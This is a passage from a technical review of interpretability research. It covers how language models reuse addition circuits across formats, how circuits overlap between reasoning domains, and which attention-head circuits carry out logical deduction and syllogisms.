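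Claude also used the feature for 6 + 9 in academic citations. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Claude had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995. The graph for this prediction contained five kinds of feature also found in plain sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 or in a year ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Claude was therefore using the feature to predict the year, and the feature was not just responding to nearby digits.

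An addition feature can also supply an intermediate result. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting 9. Other features indicate that the expression has another step, and later features combine this information with the 9 to reach 27. In a plain sum, the same addition features would lead to the final answer.

The researchers selected these examples from texts where the feature was already active, so we can't infer from them what proportion of such texts really contain a sum, or how often Claude adds without this feature. But the examples extend the evidence for reuse to a second model and to much less artificial text.

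### Digits, number words and code

The calendar researchers looked for a shared step and found one. De Varda and colleagues instead located the circuit for each format separately and then measured how much the circuits had in common. They wrote the same 2,000 problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, as in "forty-four plus twenty-two equals", and gave them to 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They defined each circuit as the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores at the last position, and computed the scores by comparing each problem with a version that had plus and minus swapped.

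| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with the digit circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means the two circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005. The models with more overlap between digits and English also tended to be more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75). The correlation was weaker for Spanish, at 0.58, and not statistically significant for Italian.

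Larger or better-trained models might have both more overlap and higher accuracy, so comparisons within a model are more informative. For each problem written in words, the researchers measured how much the digit circuit contributed to the answer. In nearly every model, it contributed more to correct answers than to wrong ones. If it contributed very little, the answer was almost always wrong, but a large contribution did not guarantee a right answer. Real activation patching confirmed the pattern in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format.

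The circuit's contribution predicted success in English about as well as the model's uncertainty about its next token did, but uncertainty was clearly the better predictor in Spanish and Italian. The method also depends on a format that the model is good at. When the researchers located Llama 3.1 8B's digit circuit using only sums the model got wrong, the circuit no longer predicted the model's accuracy on sums written in words.

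Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama models arithmetic problems as symbols, Python code and word problems, and concluded that arithmetic is "largely form-invariant at the neuron level". In the later layers of Llama 3 8B, they found 784 MLP neurons that were important for addition in all three formats. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in these layers' MLPs preserved nearly all of the model's performance if the shared set was large enough. Removing the shared neurons quickly reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

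Naganna and colleagues also labelled each shared neuron with the types of rule it seemed to follow in each format, such as responding to results in a certain range. The average overlap between labels was 0.75 for two formats and 0.64 for all three. These figures are much higher than any overlap in the study by de Varda and colleagues, but they measure something different, because they leave out neurons that are important in only one format.

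The number of shared neurons gives a fairer comparison. The researchers kept the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 per format. If the 784 shared neurons come from these full lists, about a quarter of each format's circuit appears in all three. De Varda and colleagues found a similar overlap between digits and English words, so the two studies' neuron results may differ less than their conclusions suggest.

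The two studies also changed different parts of the problem. In the Llama study, only the text around the sum varied, and the answer was always a single number token. Writing "forty-four" instead of 44 changes the form of the numbers themselves, and the model presumably has to begin its answer with a word such as "sixty". Some neurons at the last position help choose the token to write, so they would differ between formats even if the model added in the same way. The studies selected problems differently too. Naganna and colleagues used only correct answers, while de Varda and colleagues' Italian circuit mostly reflects wrong ones. When de Varda and colleagues balanced the formats so that 80% of the answers in each were correct, the circuit from any format predicted accuracy in every other format.

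Naganna and colleagues also tried to repair Llama 3 8B's mistakes. They took sums that the model got right in code or a word problem but wrong in symbols, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run to the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying those of random neurons corrected almost none. They concluded that most failures come from the wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from using a different circuit.

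The repair is good evidence that the same neurons can express the answer in every format, but weaker evidence of why the model failed. The copied activations come from late layers of a run that reached the right answer, so they may only be supplying that answer. The original mistake could have happened much earlier, for example when attention heads collected the numbers.

### Computing a sum without checking it

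In all of these tasks, the model has to produce the sum itself. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could check a sum that was already written out. They gave four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", and asked whether they were valid. All four models could complete the sum correctly every time, but their accuracy in spotting a single wrong number ranged from about 60% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 99% for the version of that model trained for mathematics.

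But if the solution said "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", all four models had great difficulty spotting the error. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right only 12.4% of the time and usually called such solutions valid. The researchers traced this to attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which they call consistency heads. These heads respond when the digits in the equation match those in the final answer, even if both are wrong. When the researchers patched six of these heads with activations from a solution whose numbers didn't match, the model could detect the repeated error.

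The model's own ability to add does not help because the sum arrives too late. The heads compare the numbers in the middle layers, but a linear readout could find the correct sum only in the higher layers, so the model has already made the comparison by the time it has computed that 5 + 8 is 13. An attention head can only read what other positions contain at its own layer, so information from layer 22 cannot reach a head in layer 12 within the same forward pass. The researchers added this connection artificially by taking the layer 22 activation at the first digit of the result and adding it to layer 1 at the second digit, which raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors by around 81 percentage points.

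They also compared the circuit for finding a mistake in the equation, which has 245 connections, with the circuit for finding a mistake in the final answer, which has 53. The circuits share 49 connections, and the researchers report an overlap of 0.92 because they divide by the size of the smaller circuit. Dividing by the size of the union, as de Varda and colleagues do, gives 0.20. Overlap figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing what each team divided by.

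A model may contain the right answer even when it writes a wrong one. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on sums of three-digit numbers, half of which it got wrong. Simple classifiers could read the first digit of the correct sum from the later layers with over 90% accuracy, regardless of what the model went on to write. The classifiers were probably using the model's work rather than adding the two numbers themselves, because the numbers were already readable at layer 5 but the answer was readable only much later.

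Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether the model was about to make a mistake. Classifiers trained on bare sums were over 80% accurate on addition steps in the model's solutions to word problems. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones without introducing errors into any correct ones. The internal signs of a correct sum therefore carried over well from bare sums to word problems, even though the model did not make full use of them.

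### The sum and the steps around it

These settings share the step that turns two numbers into a total, and it happens in similar layers. Naganna and colleagues trained a classifier that first identified most answers correctly at layer 19 of Llama 3 8B, whether the sum was in symbols, code or a word problem. That is just after the layer where Llama 3.1 8B adds months.

The work before this step varies more. Naganna and colleagues, who did not examine attention heads, point out that the restricted version of Llama 3 8B that Mamidanna and colleagues built for plain sums fails on word problems and code. Its two layers of communication between tokens are enough to deliver the numbers in a plain sum, but apparently not to work out which numbers a word problem requires. Lindsey and colleagues likewise note that Claude has to recognise that a citation requires addition before its addition features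 can help, and leave open how it does so.

Wording has a large effect on calendar questions too. Llama 3.1 8B got 81% of the plain month questions right, but only 19% when Feucht and colleagues asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth. The 28 neurons were also less dominant for a question about the time of a flight. Removing them lowered accuracy from 39% to 23%, while removing all the other neurons in layer 18 lowered it to 20%, so the other neurons mattered about as much.

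Addition therefore carries over to problems that contain a sum, with the model reusing both the neurons and the procedure. But other components have to find the numbers, interpret the total and check it, and many failures happen in those steps. When Llama 3.1 8B named the wrong month, patching its result into a plain sum revealed the right total 63% of the time. Asked for twenty months after October, for example, it could reach 30 and still fail to convert that to June. Even a perfect account of how the model adds would not explain most of those wrong answers.

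## Comparing the circuits for different kinds of reasoning in one model

Month questions and word problems contain a sum, so it makes obvious sense for a model to reuse its addition neurons for them. To find out whether a model also uses the same components for tasks without a sum, such as syllogisms or stories about how somebody feels, researchers locate a circuit for each task in one model and compare the circuits.

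Han and colleagues published the largest such comparison in August 2026. They gave 46 tasks to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight of the tasks test language, mostly grammar. Twenty test formal reasoning, of which nine are arithmetic, four are logic and seven are code or simple algorithms. Nine are about the physical world, such as judging whether an object will float, and nine are social, such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition. No task tests planning.

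The researchers kept only pairs of prompts where the model answered both versions correctly. They then used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last position of the prompt. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the right answer (1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest).

The circuits for two tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. Both overlaps are far above the 0.05% expected by chance. This means that two circuits from the same domain share about 23% of their neurons, and two from different domains share about 6%.

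The researchers tested whether the neurons selected for one task matter to another by overwriting their values while the model worked on the second task. Suppose the first task is subtraction and the second is "Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel?" The subtraction neurons receive the values they would have had if Ali had lost. If they help the model infer Ali's feelings, the model should be more likely to answer that Ali is sad. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they came from different domains.

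| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost within the domain | Points lost in other domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Han and colleagues conclude that language models develop the same modular organisation as the human brain. In all six models, overlap was 3.5 to 5.9 times higher within domains than across them. But the overall averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, because its twenty tasks account for 190 of the 290 within-domain task pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19 points.

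The evidence for a separate social system is the weakest. Overwriting the neurons from one social task lowered scores on the other social tasks by only 7.9 points. The difference from the 2.0-point drop elsewhere was not statistically significant. Most of the social tasks ask about emotions, relationships or norms. The only one about beliefs asks whether Ali, who is in a bakery and sees a candle there, believes or doubts that the candle is there. Ali's belief follows directly from what Ali sees, so the task doesn't test mistaken beliefs like Anna's about where her keys are.

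The size of the losses also depends on the kind of ablation. Replacing a neuron's value with its value from the altered prompt does more damage than removing its contribution, because the new value pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the values of neurons from one formal task in this way lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points. Setting the same neurons to zero lowered them by 6.2 points, and setting the neurons to their average value lowered them by 8.0. Losses in other domains shrank in proportion, so the neurons do specialise, but the model can evidently do most formal tasks without the neurons that matter most to a related one.

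When the researchers overwrote formal neurons, performance in other domains fell by 3.0 points. This is the most useful figure for arithmetic because it shows that the neurons that matter most for formal tasks, including sums, contribute little to answers about objects and people. Knowing that a neuron responds to sums between 150 and 180 is therefore unlikely to help explain how the model infers that Ali is sad.

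### Where logic belongs

It is harder to tell whether the same is true of deduction, because the averages treat arithmetic, logic and code as one domain. Han and colleagues show arithmetic's separate overlaps with logic and with code only in a diagram, without figures, and they rescaled the overlaps to make the diagram easier to read. They report that mathematics and code share substantially more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning do, but they do not report on logic separately.

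The average overlap for formal reasoning could be 14.2% even if arithmetic and logic circuits overlapped very little, because only 36 of the 190 pairs match an arithmetic task with a logic task. If those 36 pairs averaged just 3.1%, the same as formal reasoning's overlap with other domains, the other 154 would need to average only 16.8% to produce the reported figure.

The researchers also used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups by overlap. The groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. That is a good match overall, but it is weak evidence about logic, because the score would still have been about 0.81 if the algorithm had put three of the four logic tasks with the physical ones and everything else in the right place.

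A further problem with the logic tasks is that, in three of the four, the two versions of a prompt contain the same premises and differ only in whether the question asks which conclusion is right or which is wrong. For example, the premises might be that farmers are proud, proud people are smart and smart people are bold. The model has to choose between "farmers are bold" and "farmers may not be bold".

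Patching misses any component whose activation is the same in both versions, which here includes any neuron that computes that farmers are bold. It gives high scores to neurons that detect "right" or "wrong" and use it to select an answer. These three circuits may therefore describe how the model handles the polarity of a question, in which case a low overlap with arithmetic would be weak evidence about deduction.

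Only the syllogisms in plain English avoid this, by changing "some" to "all" in the conclusion so that the model has to judge a different inference. Another solution would be to keep the question and change a premise. Given "U or W" and "not U", W must be true, and changing the second premise to "not W" makes U true. But a model could still get both right by naming the letter that never has "not" in front of it. Two of the physical tasks also reverse the question, for instance by asking which object is harder to stack instead of easier.

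Code raises the opposite concern, because its overlap with arithmetic could come from code tasks that include arithmetic. One task asks for the output of a short function that multiplies a number by 4 and adds 3, and another multiplies numbers in a loop. The model may be reusing its arithmetic neurons to do this arithmetic, as it does with months and word problems. The overlap between arithmetic and the code tasks that need no calculation would be more informative. In one of these, the model picks the fifth item from a list of fruit, and in another it decides whether a score means "win" or "lose".

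### Arithmetic, grammar and tracking objects

An earlier comparison by Hanna and colleagues found much less order. They studied ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Half the tasks test grammar and word meaning, while the rest use language for something else, such as remembering which box holds the apple, naming a capital or completing a span of years. The circuits consist of connections between attention heads, MLPs and the model's input and output. Each circuit is just large enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.85, which requires between 0.71% and 3.00% of a model's connections on average, depending on the task.

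The median overlap between pairs of tasks was 0.11. It was 0.15 when both tasks were about grammar or word meaning, and 0.11 when only one was or neither was. By this measure, tasks about grammar or word meaning hardly form a group of their own. The clearest group, with an average overlap of 0.27, contained three tasks that require finding something mentioned earlier: who receives a gift, what colour an object is and what is in a box.

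In Llama 3 8B, the circuit for plain arithmetic such as "25 + 3 =" did not overlap especially strongly with the one for spans of years, although both tasks depend on the size of numbers. This suggests that findings about arithmetic may not carry over even to the most closely related tasks.

Every circuit contained all of the model's MLPs, and nearly all the connections shared by every circuit were between MLPs. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone". Excluding the backbone shrank the circuits by half or more but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same MLP while having little in common.

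Cross-task faithfulness separated the two kinds of task more clearly. Its median was 0.11 among tasks about grammar or word meaning and 0.14 among the others, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the two kinds, depending on which kind the circuit came from. All these values are low, and most circuits failed at most other tasks. But when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, the grammar and word-meaning tasks separated completely from the rest.

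In October 2026, Kisako and colleagues compared arithmetic with language in more detail, using five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their tasks included solving three-term sums, both in digits and in words, and spelling out a sum without solving it.

They also included two parsing tasks designed to be as similar as possible. In one, the model has to name the part of 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first, which is 2 * 5. In the other, it has to find the main word of the smallest phrase in a sentence. The answer is "students" in "many students study", where the smallest phrase is "many students", and "study" in "students often study", where it is "often study". If a model had one mechanism for nested structure, the circuit for each parsing task should do fairly well on the other task.

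The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with circuits made of the top 2.5% of connections. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a task on which the researchers tested it.

| Circuit | Sums in digits | Order of operations | Sentence parsing | Subject–verb agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sums in digits | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Sums in words | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
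| Spelling out a sum | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Order of operations | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Sentence parsing | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 1.60 |
| Naming a category | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

The parsing circuits did poorly on each other's tasks, scoring 0.12 and 0.26, while the circuit for sums in words did almost as well on sums in digits as the digit circuit. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language have largely separate circuits, with no clear evidence of a shared mechanism for structure.

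Other numbers in the table show a less clean separation. Spelling out a sum requires no calculation, yet the spelling circuit scored 0.41 on sums, about 70% of the arithmetic circuit's score. The circuit for naming a category, as in "roses, and other flowers", scored 0.34. Kisako and colleagues suspect that spelling needs fewer than 2.5% of connections and that the circuit therefore includes extra ones. When they made each circuit in Qwen3-8B just large enough for its own task, the spelling circuits did worse on other tasks and the separation became clearer.

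On the order of operations, the circuit for subject–verb agreement scored 0.40, almost as much as the circuit for sums, even though grammatical agreement has nothing to do with multiplying before adding. One likely reason is that the researchers scored only the first token of the answer. For the answer 2 * 5, that token is 2, so a circuit can get credit for favouring the right number without identifying the calculation. When they scored complete answers in Qwen3-8B, the circuits for agreement and categories did worse.

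The order-of-operations circuit also recovered only 0.29 on sums, even though a person would have to work out the order before calculating. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may process several terms at once or rely on heuristics, rather than working out the order as a separate step. So even within arithmetic, we can't assume that a model solving a whole problem reuses the circuit it has for one part of it.

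Results for attention heads are similar. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) looked for the heads that Gemma-9B needs to tell correct examples from incorrect ones in three tasks. The tasks used grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, equations such as 1338 + 88 = 1426, and short word problems, such as one about Tim eating two of his five apples. They ran a randomised search 20 times for each task and compared the heads it selected most often.

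The circuits for grammar and equations shared about 20% of their heads with a lenient cutoff and about 9% with a stricter one. The circuits for equations and word problems shared about 10% with the stricter cutoff. The heads that the search selected most consistently hardly overlapped. Chowdhary and colleagues infer that grammar and equations share weak heads, while equations and word problems share strong ones. A difference of one percentage point in a single model is too small to support this conclusion.

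The search also selected somewhat different heads across runs, which Chowdhary and colleagues take as a sign that several sets of heads may do the same job. The false equations were off by half the correct answer, so the model could have rejected them with a rough estimate.

### How much an overlap figure can show

Any comparison of circuits depends on how many components the researchers keep. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with four cutoffs. The last column gives the overlap expected from random selections of the same size.

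| Neurons kept per task | Within domains | Across domains | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Overlap within domains is 5.4 times as high as overlap across domains with the strictest cutoff, but only 1.4 times as high with the loosest. Some of this drop is inevitable, since larger sets taken from the same neurons have to overlap more. Han and colleagues also point out that the most important neurons are the most specialised.

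That is probably right, but the less specialised neurons matter too. In Qwen2.5-32B, overwriting the top 5% of neurons lowered scores on tasks in other domains by 16.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the top 0.1%. Describing the model as a set of separate systems therefore fits its most important neurons much better than the rest.

Including lower-ranked neurons can also make circuits look less alike. Naganna and colleagues found that the overlap between circuits for sums written as symbols, code and word problems was highest when they kept 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and declined as they added more.

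It is also unclear what counts as a low overlap. With a 1% cutoff, Han and colleagues found an overlap of 4.7% between tasks from different domains, such as sums and stories about feelings. With the same cutoff, de Varda and colleagues found only 6.9% between sums in digits and the same sums in Italian words. The comparison is rough, because de Varda and colleagues included much smaller models, most of which failed at Italian. Even so, it shows that two tasks can require the same calculation and still have a low overlap.

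Another limitation is that Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last position. This suits arithmetic, since Mamidanna and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B can do nearly all the computation for adding three numbers there. But in a story, the model might infer how Ali feels while it processes the words about the competition, and only retrieve the result at the end. The neurons at the last position would then turn that result into a word, and comparing them with arithmetic neurons would miss the inference.

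Scoring only MLP neurons also leaves out attention heads. The resulting circuit would omit the heads that Bertolazzi et al. found to compare two written numbers, as well as any heads that retrieve a premise or a character's belief. The circuits of connections in Hanna et al. and Kisako et al. include attention heads but treat each MLP as a single unit, so they cannot show whether two tasks use the same neurons within an MLP.

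Circuits can also overlap because the prompts are about similar things. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings, so neurons that respond only to the topic could produce the same groups. Han and colleagues checked this by running the analysis on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). It got both versions right in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. GPT-2 scored below the 25% expected from guessing on those three types because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions.

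GPT-2's circuits grouped somewhat by domain, overlapping 2.7 times as much within domains as across them. Nearly all of this grouping came from language, the only domain in which the model performed above chance. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. The datasets and the method therefore don't produce the larger models' grouping by themselves. However, GPT-2 represents the meaning of a text much more crudely than the larger models do, so the comparison can't show whether their circuits form groups because they reason better or because they represent the subject of each prompt more precisely.

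As a second control, the researchers grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were, using shared words, the meanings of single words and the meanings of whole sentences. The best of these groupings, based on sentence meaning, scored 0.39 for recovering the four domains, compared with 0.78 for grouping by neuron overlap.

They then estimated how much being in the same domain raises overlap between tasks whose prompts are equally similar. The effect was 0.14 standard deviations when they controlled for sentence meaning, and between 0.38 and 0.47 when they controlled for simpler measures of similarity. The domain effect remained in every case, but similarity in meaning seems to account for a good part of it.

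These controls do not account for the form of the answer. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template that gives two worked examples and then a new case for the model to label, and three of the social tasks also use two worked examples. Circuits for these tasks could overlap because the model produces labels in the same way, even if the reasoning behind them differs.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that attention heads selected on a symbolic task also affected the model's answers when the prompts were in ordinary language. But the paper acknowledges that both versions ask for a yes or a no, so the heads might be helping to produce the answer rather than to weigh the evidence.

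Cross-task faithfulness makes up for some of these weaknesses. Kisako and colleagues think that a few connections account for much of their models' performance on several tasks, and they warn that two mechanisms with low overlap are not necessarily independent.

But faithfulness can also overstate how alike two mechanisms are, as the agreement circuit's score on the order of operations suggests.

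### The same procedure in different components

Neither measure can detect when a model uses the same algorithm for two tasks but runs it on different components. The model might need separate neurons for similar steps in arithmetic and deduction, because the inputs and output words differ.

Han and colleagues suggest that the separation benefits a model by keeping its computations from interfering when a text requires several at once, and by keeping learning in one domain from disrupting another. If so, a model could quite plausibly end up with several copies of a useful procedure.

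Merullo and colleagues compared a gift task and a colour task in GPT-2 Medium in 2023. The same late heads copy the answer from the prompt in both tasks, but a different group of three heads directs them in each. These six heads would count as a difference in a tally of shared heads, although both groups guide the same copying step.

Merullo and colleagues also tested the similarity directly. The three heads that mark the name to avoid in the gift task were active in the colour task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. The researchers adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit work more like the gift circuit. Accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and later heads responded as expected from the account of the gift task. This is better evidence of a shared procedure than the 25 heads the circuits have in common, because the researchers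 used what they knew about one task to predict and correct the model's behaviour on the other.

In GPT-2 small, however, Merullo and colleagues found essentially no overlap between the circuit for working out who receives a gift and the circuit for completing a span of years, either in the attention heads they use or in what those heads do.

A similar test for arithmetic and logic would start from a known finding about sums, for example that attention heads in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B move the numbers to the last position, where MLPs combine them. If the model processes premises in the same way, patching a premise's own position should change the answer only when done before those layers, and patching the last position should change it only when done after them. This prediction could hold even if the two tasks shared no neurons, and it could fail in a model whose circuits for sums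 and syllogisms overlap heavily.

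## How language models carry out logical deduction

Several teams have studied deduction in isolation, mostly using premises about letters so that a model can't answer from facts learned in training. Their results are a first test of whether information from premises moves through a model the way information about numbers does.

### Four groups of heads

In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B small logic problems with two rules and three facts. For example, the rules might be that K or L implies M and that R implies S, and the facts might be that K is true, L is false and R is true. The model has to determine whether M is true. After seeing a few solved examples, the models answer with a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, here that K is true. To produce the first token, K, a model has to find the rule about M, look up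 the facts that the rule mentions and pick the true one. Whenever a model got an "or" problem wrong, its first mistake was this token.

If the question is about S instead, the first token should be R. The researchers patched activations between versions that differed only in the question, and found 13 important attention heads in Gemma-2-9B. They sorted the heads into four groups:

| Heads | Layers | Where they act | What they do in the example |
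| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four rule-locating heads | 19 to 23 | The M in the question | Attend to the rule that ends in M |
| Three mover heads | 20 to 24 | End of the prompt | Copy information about the rule from the M in the question |
| Four fact-processing heads | 24 to 26 | End of the prompt | Attend to the fact that K is true |
| Two decision heads | 28 and 30 | End of the prompt | Attend to K itself, which becomes the answer |

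An attention head selects a position by comparing a search signal with the label, or key, at each earlier position. When the researchers patched in keys from a prompt with the two rules in the opposite order, patching the rule-locating heads changed the answer most, which is good evidence that these heads find the rule by matching. The mover heads, by contrast, attend to the question's letter whichever letter it is, and only the information they copy changes with the letter.

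To test the whole circuit, Hong and colleagues froze every attention head outside it at the value it has when the question is about S. A score of 1 means the model favours K over R as strongly as usual, and −1 means it favours R over K just as strongly.

| Heads left to run normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| All four groups | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All but the rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
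| All but the mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

Each of the four groups of heads is necessary, and together they are nearly sufficient, though only with the MLPs running. The score also compares K with R, so a circuit could score well by finding the right rule without determining which of K and L is true. The evidence about that step comes from a separate experiment that swapped the truth values of K and L. Patching the keys of one set of four heads in Mistral-7B, two of them fact-processing heads, moved the model about a third of the way to the other answer.

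Gemma-2-27B, which had to handle "and" as well as "or", has heads of all four kinds, plus some that attend to the word "and" or "or". Some of its fact-processing heads also affect the output without going through the decision heads. Hong and colleagues had too little computing power to study this model as thoroughly, and they report no sufficiency test for it.

Three-layer transformers trained only on these deduction problems reached near-perfect accuracy, but they mixed the steps together, and a partial answer was already readable after the second layer. These results had suggested that pretrained language models would work in a less orderly way than they do. The pretrained models do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question, so the small networks were a misleading guide to how language models solve these problems.

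### Eleven rules and a reversed prompt

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for an internal organisation that holds across many kinds of problem. Their benchmark, PropLogic-MI, has 20,000 pairs of problems based on 11 laws of logic. For example, given that A is true, B is false and C is "not A or not B", the model must immediately answer whether C is true. Two-step problems use the result of one expression in another. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Qwen3.

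The researchers replaced the activations of the facts, the expression or the question with the average over the whole prompt, one layer at a time. Most of the damage occurred in the early layers for the facts, the middle layers for the expression and the late layers for the question. This order was the same in all four models, for both one-step and two-step problems.

The prompt also presented the facts, the expression and the question in that order, so the order of the stages might have come from the order of the text. To test this, Chen and colleagues put the expression before the facts. The stages kept their order but moved closer together.

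When the facts came before the expression, patching single tokens had the most effect at the truth values in the early layers, at the end of the expression in the middle layers and at the end of the prompt in the late layers. Llama 3 8B can add without passing information through an intermediate position between the numbers and the last token. Deduction may not need this step either. When the expression comes first, its tokens cannot hold any information about the facts, because a token's representation cannot depend on later tokens. Qwen3 solved fewer problems in this order, but Llama and Mistral did about as well in both.

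The models also seem to look up the facts again, which is a clearer departure from addition. Restoring a truth value at its own position in the late layers still changed the answer, which can happen only if attention heads read that position again. The effect was stronger in two-step problems and, among problems with the same number of steps, tended to be stronger for harder rules (average correlation 0.45). In the middle layers, the truth values also seemed to pass to other mentions of the variables, but this was clear only in Qwen3 and negligible in Mistral.

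All of these results come from pairs in which the model got both versions right. With the facts first, Qwen3-8B did this on about 75% of pairs, but Llama did on only 38% and Mistral on 35%. Random guessing would get both true-or-false answers right 25% of the time, so many of the pairs for Llama and Mistral could be lucky guesses.

That may be partly why the evidence about individual heads is also clearest in Qwen3. In that model, removing the heads that retrieve facts, or those that carry information within one part of the prompt, lowered accuracy far more than removing random heads. Llama got only 60% right with all its heads in place. Removing eight heads of any of the three types that Chen and colleagues distinguish lowered its accuracy to about 55%, and removing 64 lowered it no further. In Mistral, even removing random heads greatly reduced accuracy.

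### Syllogisms and the pull of belief

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They measured how strongly the model favours C over B. Some early heads push the model towards B, because B followed the same words in the first premise. Other heads detect that B occurs twice, and a head in layer 11 then suppresses B. Later heads carry C to the end of the prompt. When the terms were letters, this circuit was necessary and sufficient.

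The procedure closely resembles how GPT-2 Medium identifies who receives a gift, where heads also detect a repeated name and mark it as one to avoid. It is a poor substitute for logic because suppressing the repeated term would also favour C after "All A are B. All C are B", which doesn't establish whether A are C. The study included only valid syllogisms, so it does not test this case.

Kim and colleagues tested the circuit on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid whatever the terms refer to. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which the model was at least 60% accurate. The model's accuracy was below 60% on all ten forms with a negative premise, and 4% on one of them.

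Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words. The circuit was still necessary, but on its own it restored the model's performance only when the premises were true, as in an argument that men are mortal because humans are, and not when they were false, as in an argument that pilots are blond because people are. The subject of the argument, such as "men" or "pilots", should not affect the choice between the other two terms. Changing it made no difference on average with letters, but with words it lowered the model's preference for the right answer. They infer that additional attention heads bring in knowledge of the world.

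*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) shows the same problem in larger models. When Qwen2.5-32B had to judge arguments without writing out its reasoning, it recognised all the valid arguments whose conclusions were true, but only 61% of those whose conclusions were false, such as "some dogs are cats". It also judged about a third of the invalid arguments with true conclusions to be valid.

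To find the source of the bias, the researchers subtracted the average activations behind "invalid" verdicts from those behind "valid" ones. They did the same for judgements about whether single statements were true. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding or subtracting either direction in some late layers often reversed the other kind of judgement. The directions for two control judgements, including whether a request was harmful, were much less similar to the validity direction.

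Models whose directions for truth and validity were more alike also tended to be more biased, but this similarity can't fully explain the bias. Across the models, written reasoning reduced the bias without significantly changing how similar the directions were. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote out its reasoning, for example, the average effect of plausibility on its accuracy fell from about 35 percentage points to 10.

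Research on arithmetic gives little sign of this problem, because what a model has learned about the world seldom conflicts with the right answer to a sum. The closest case is GPT-2's completion of year spans, where what the model had learned about the length of wars affected the results.

### Deduction over several steps

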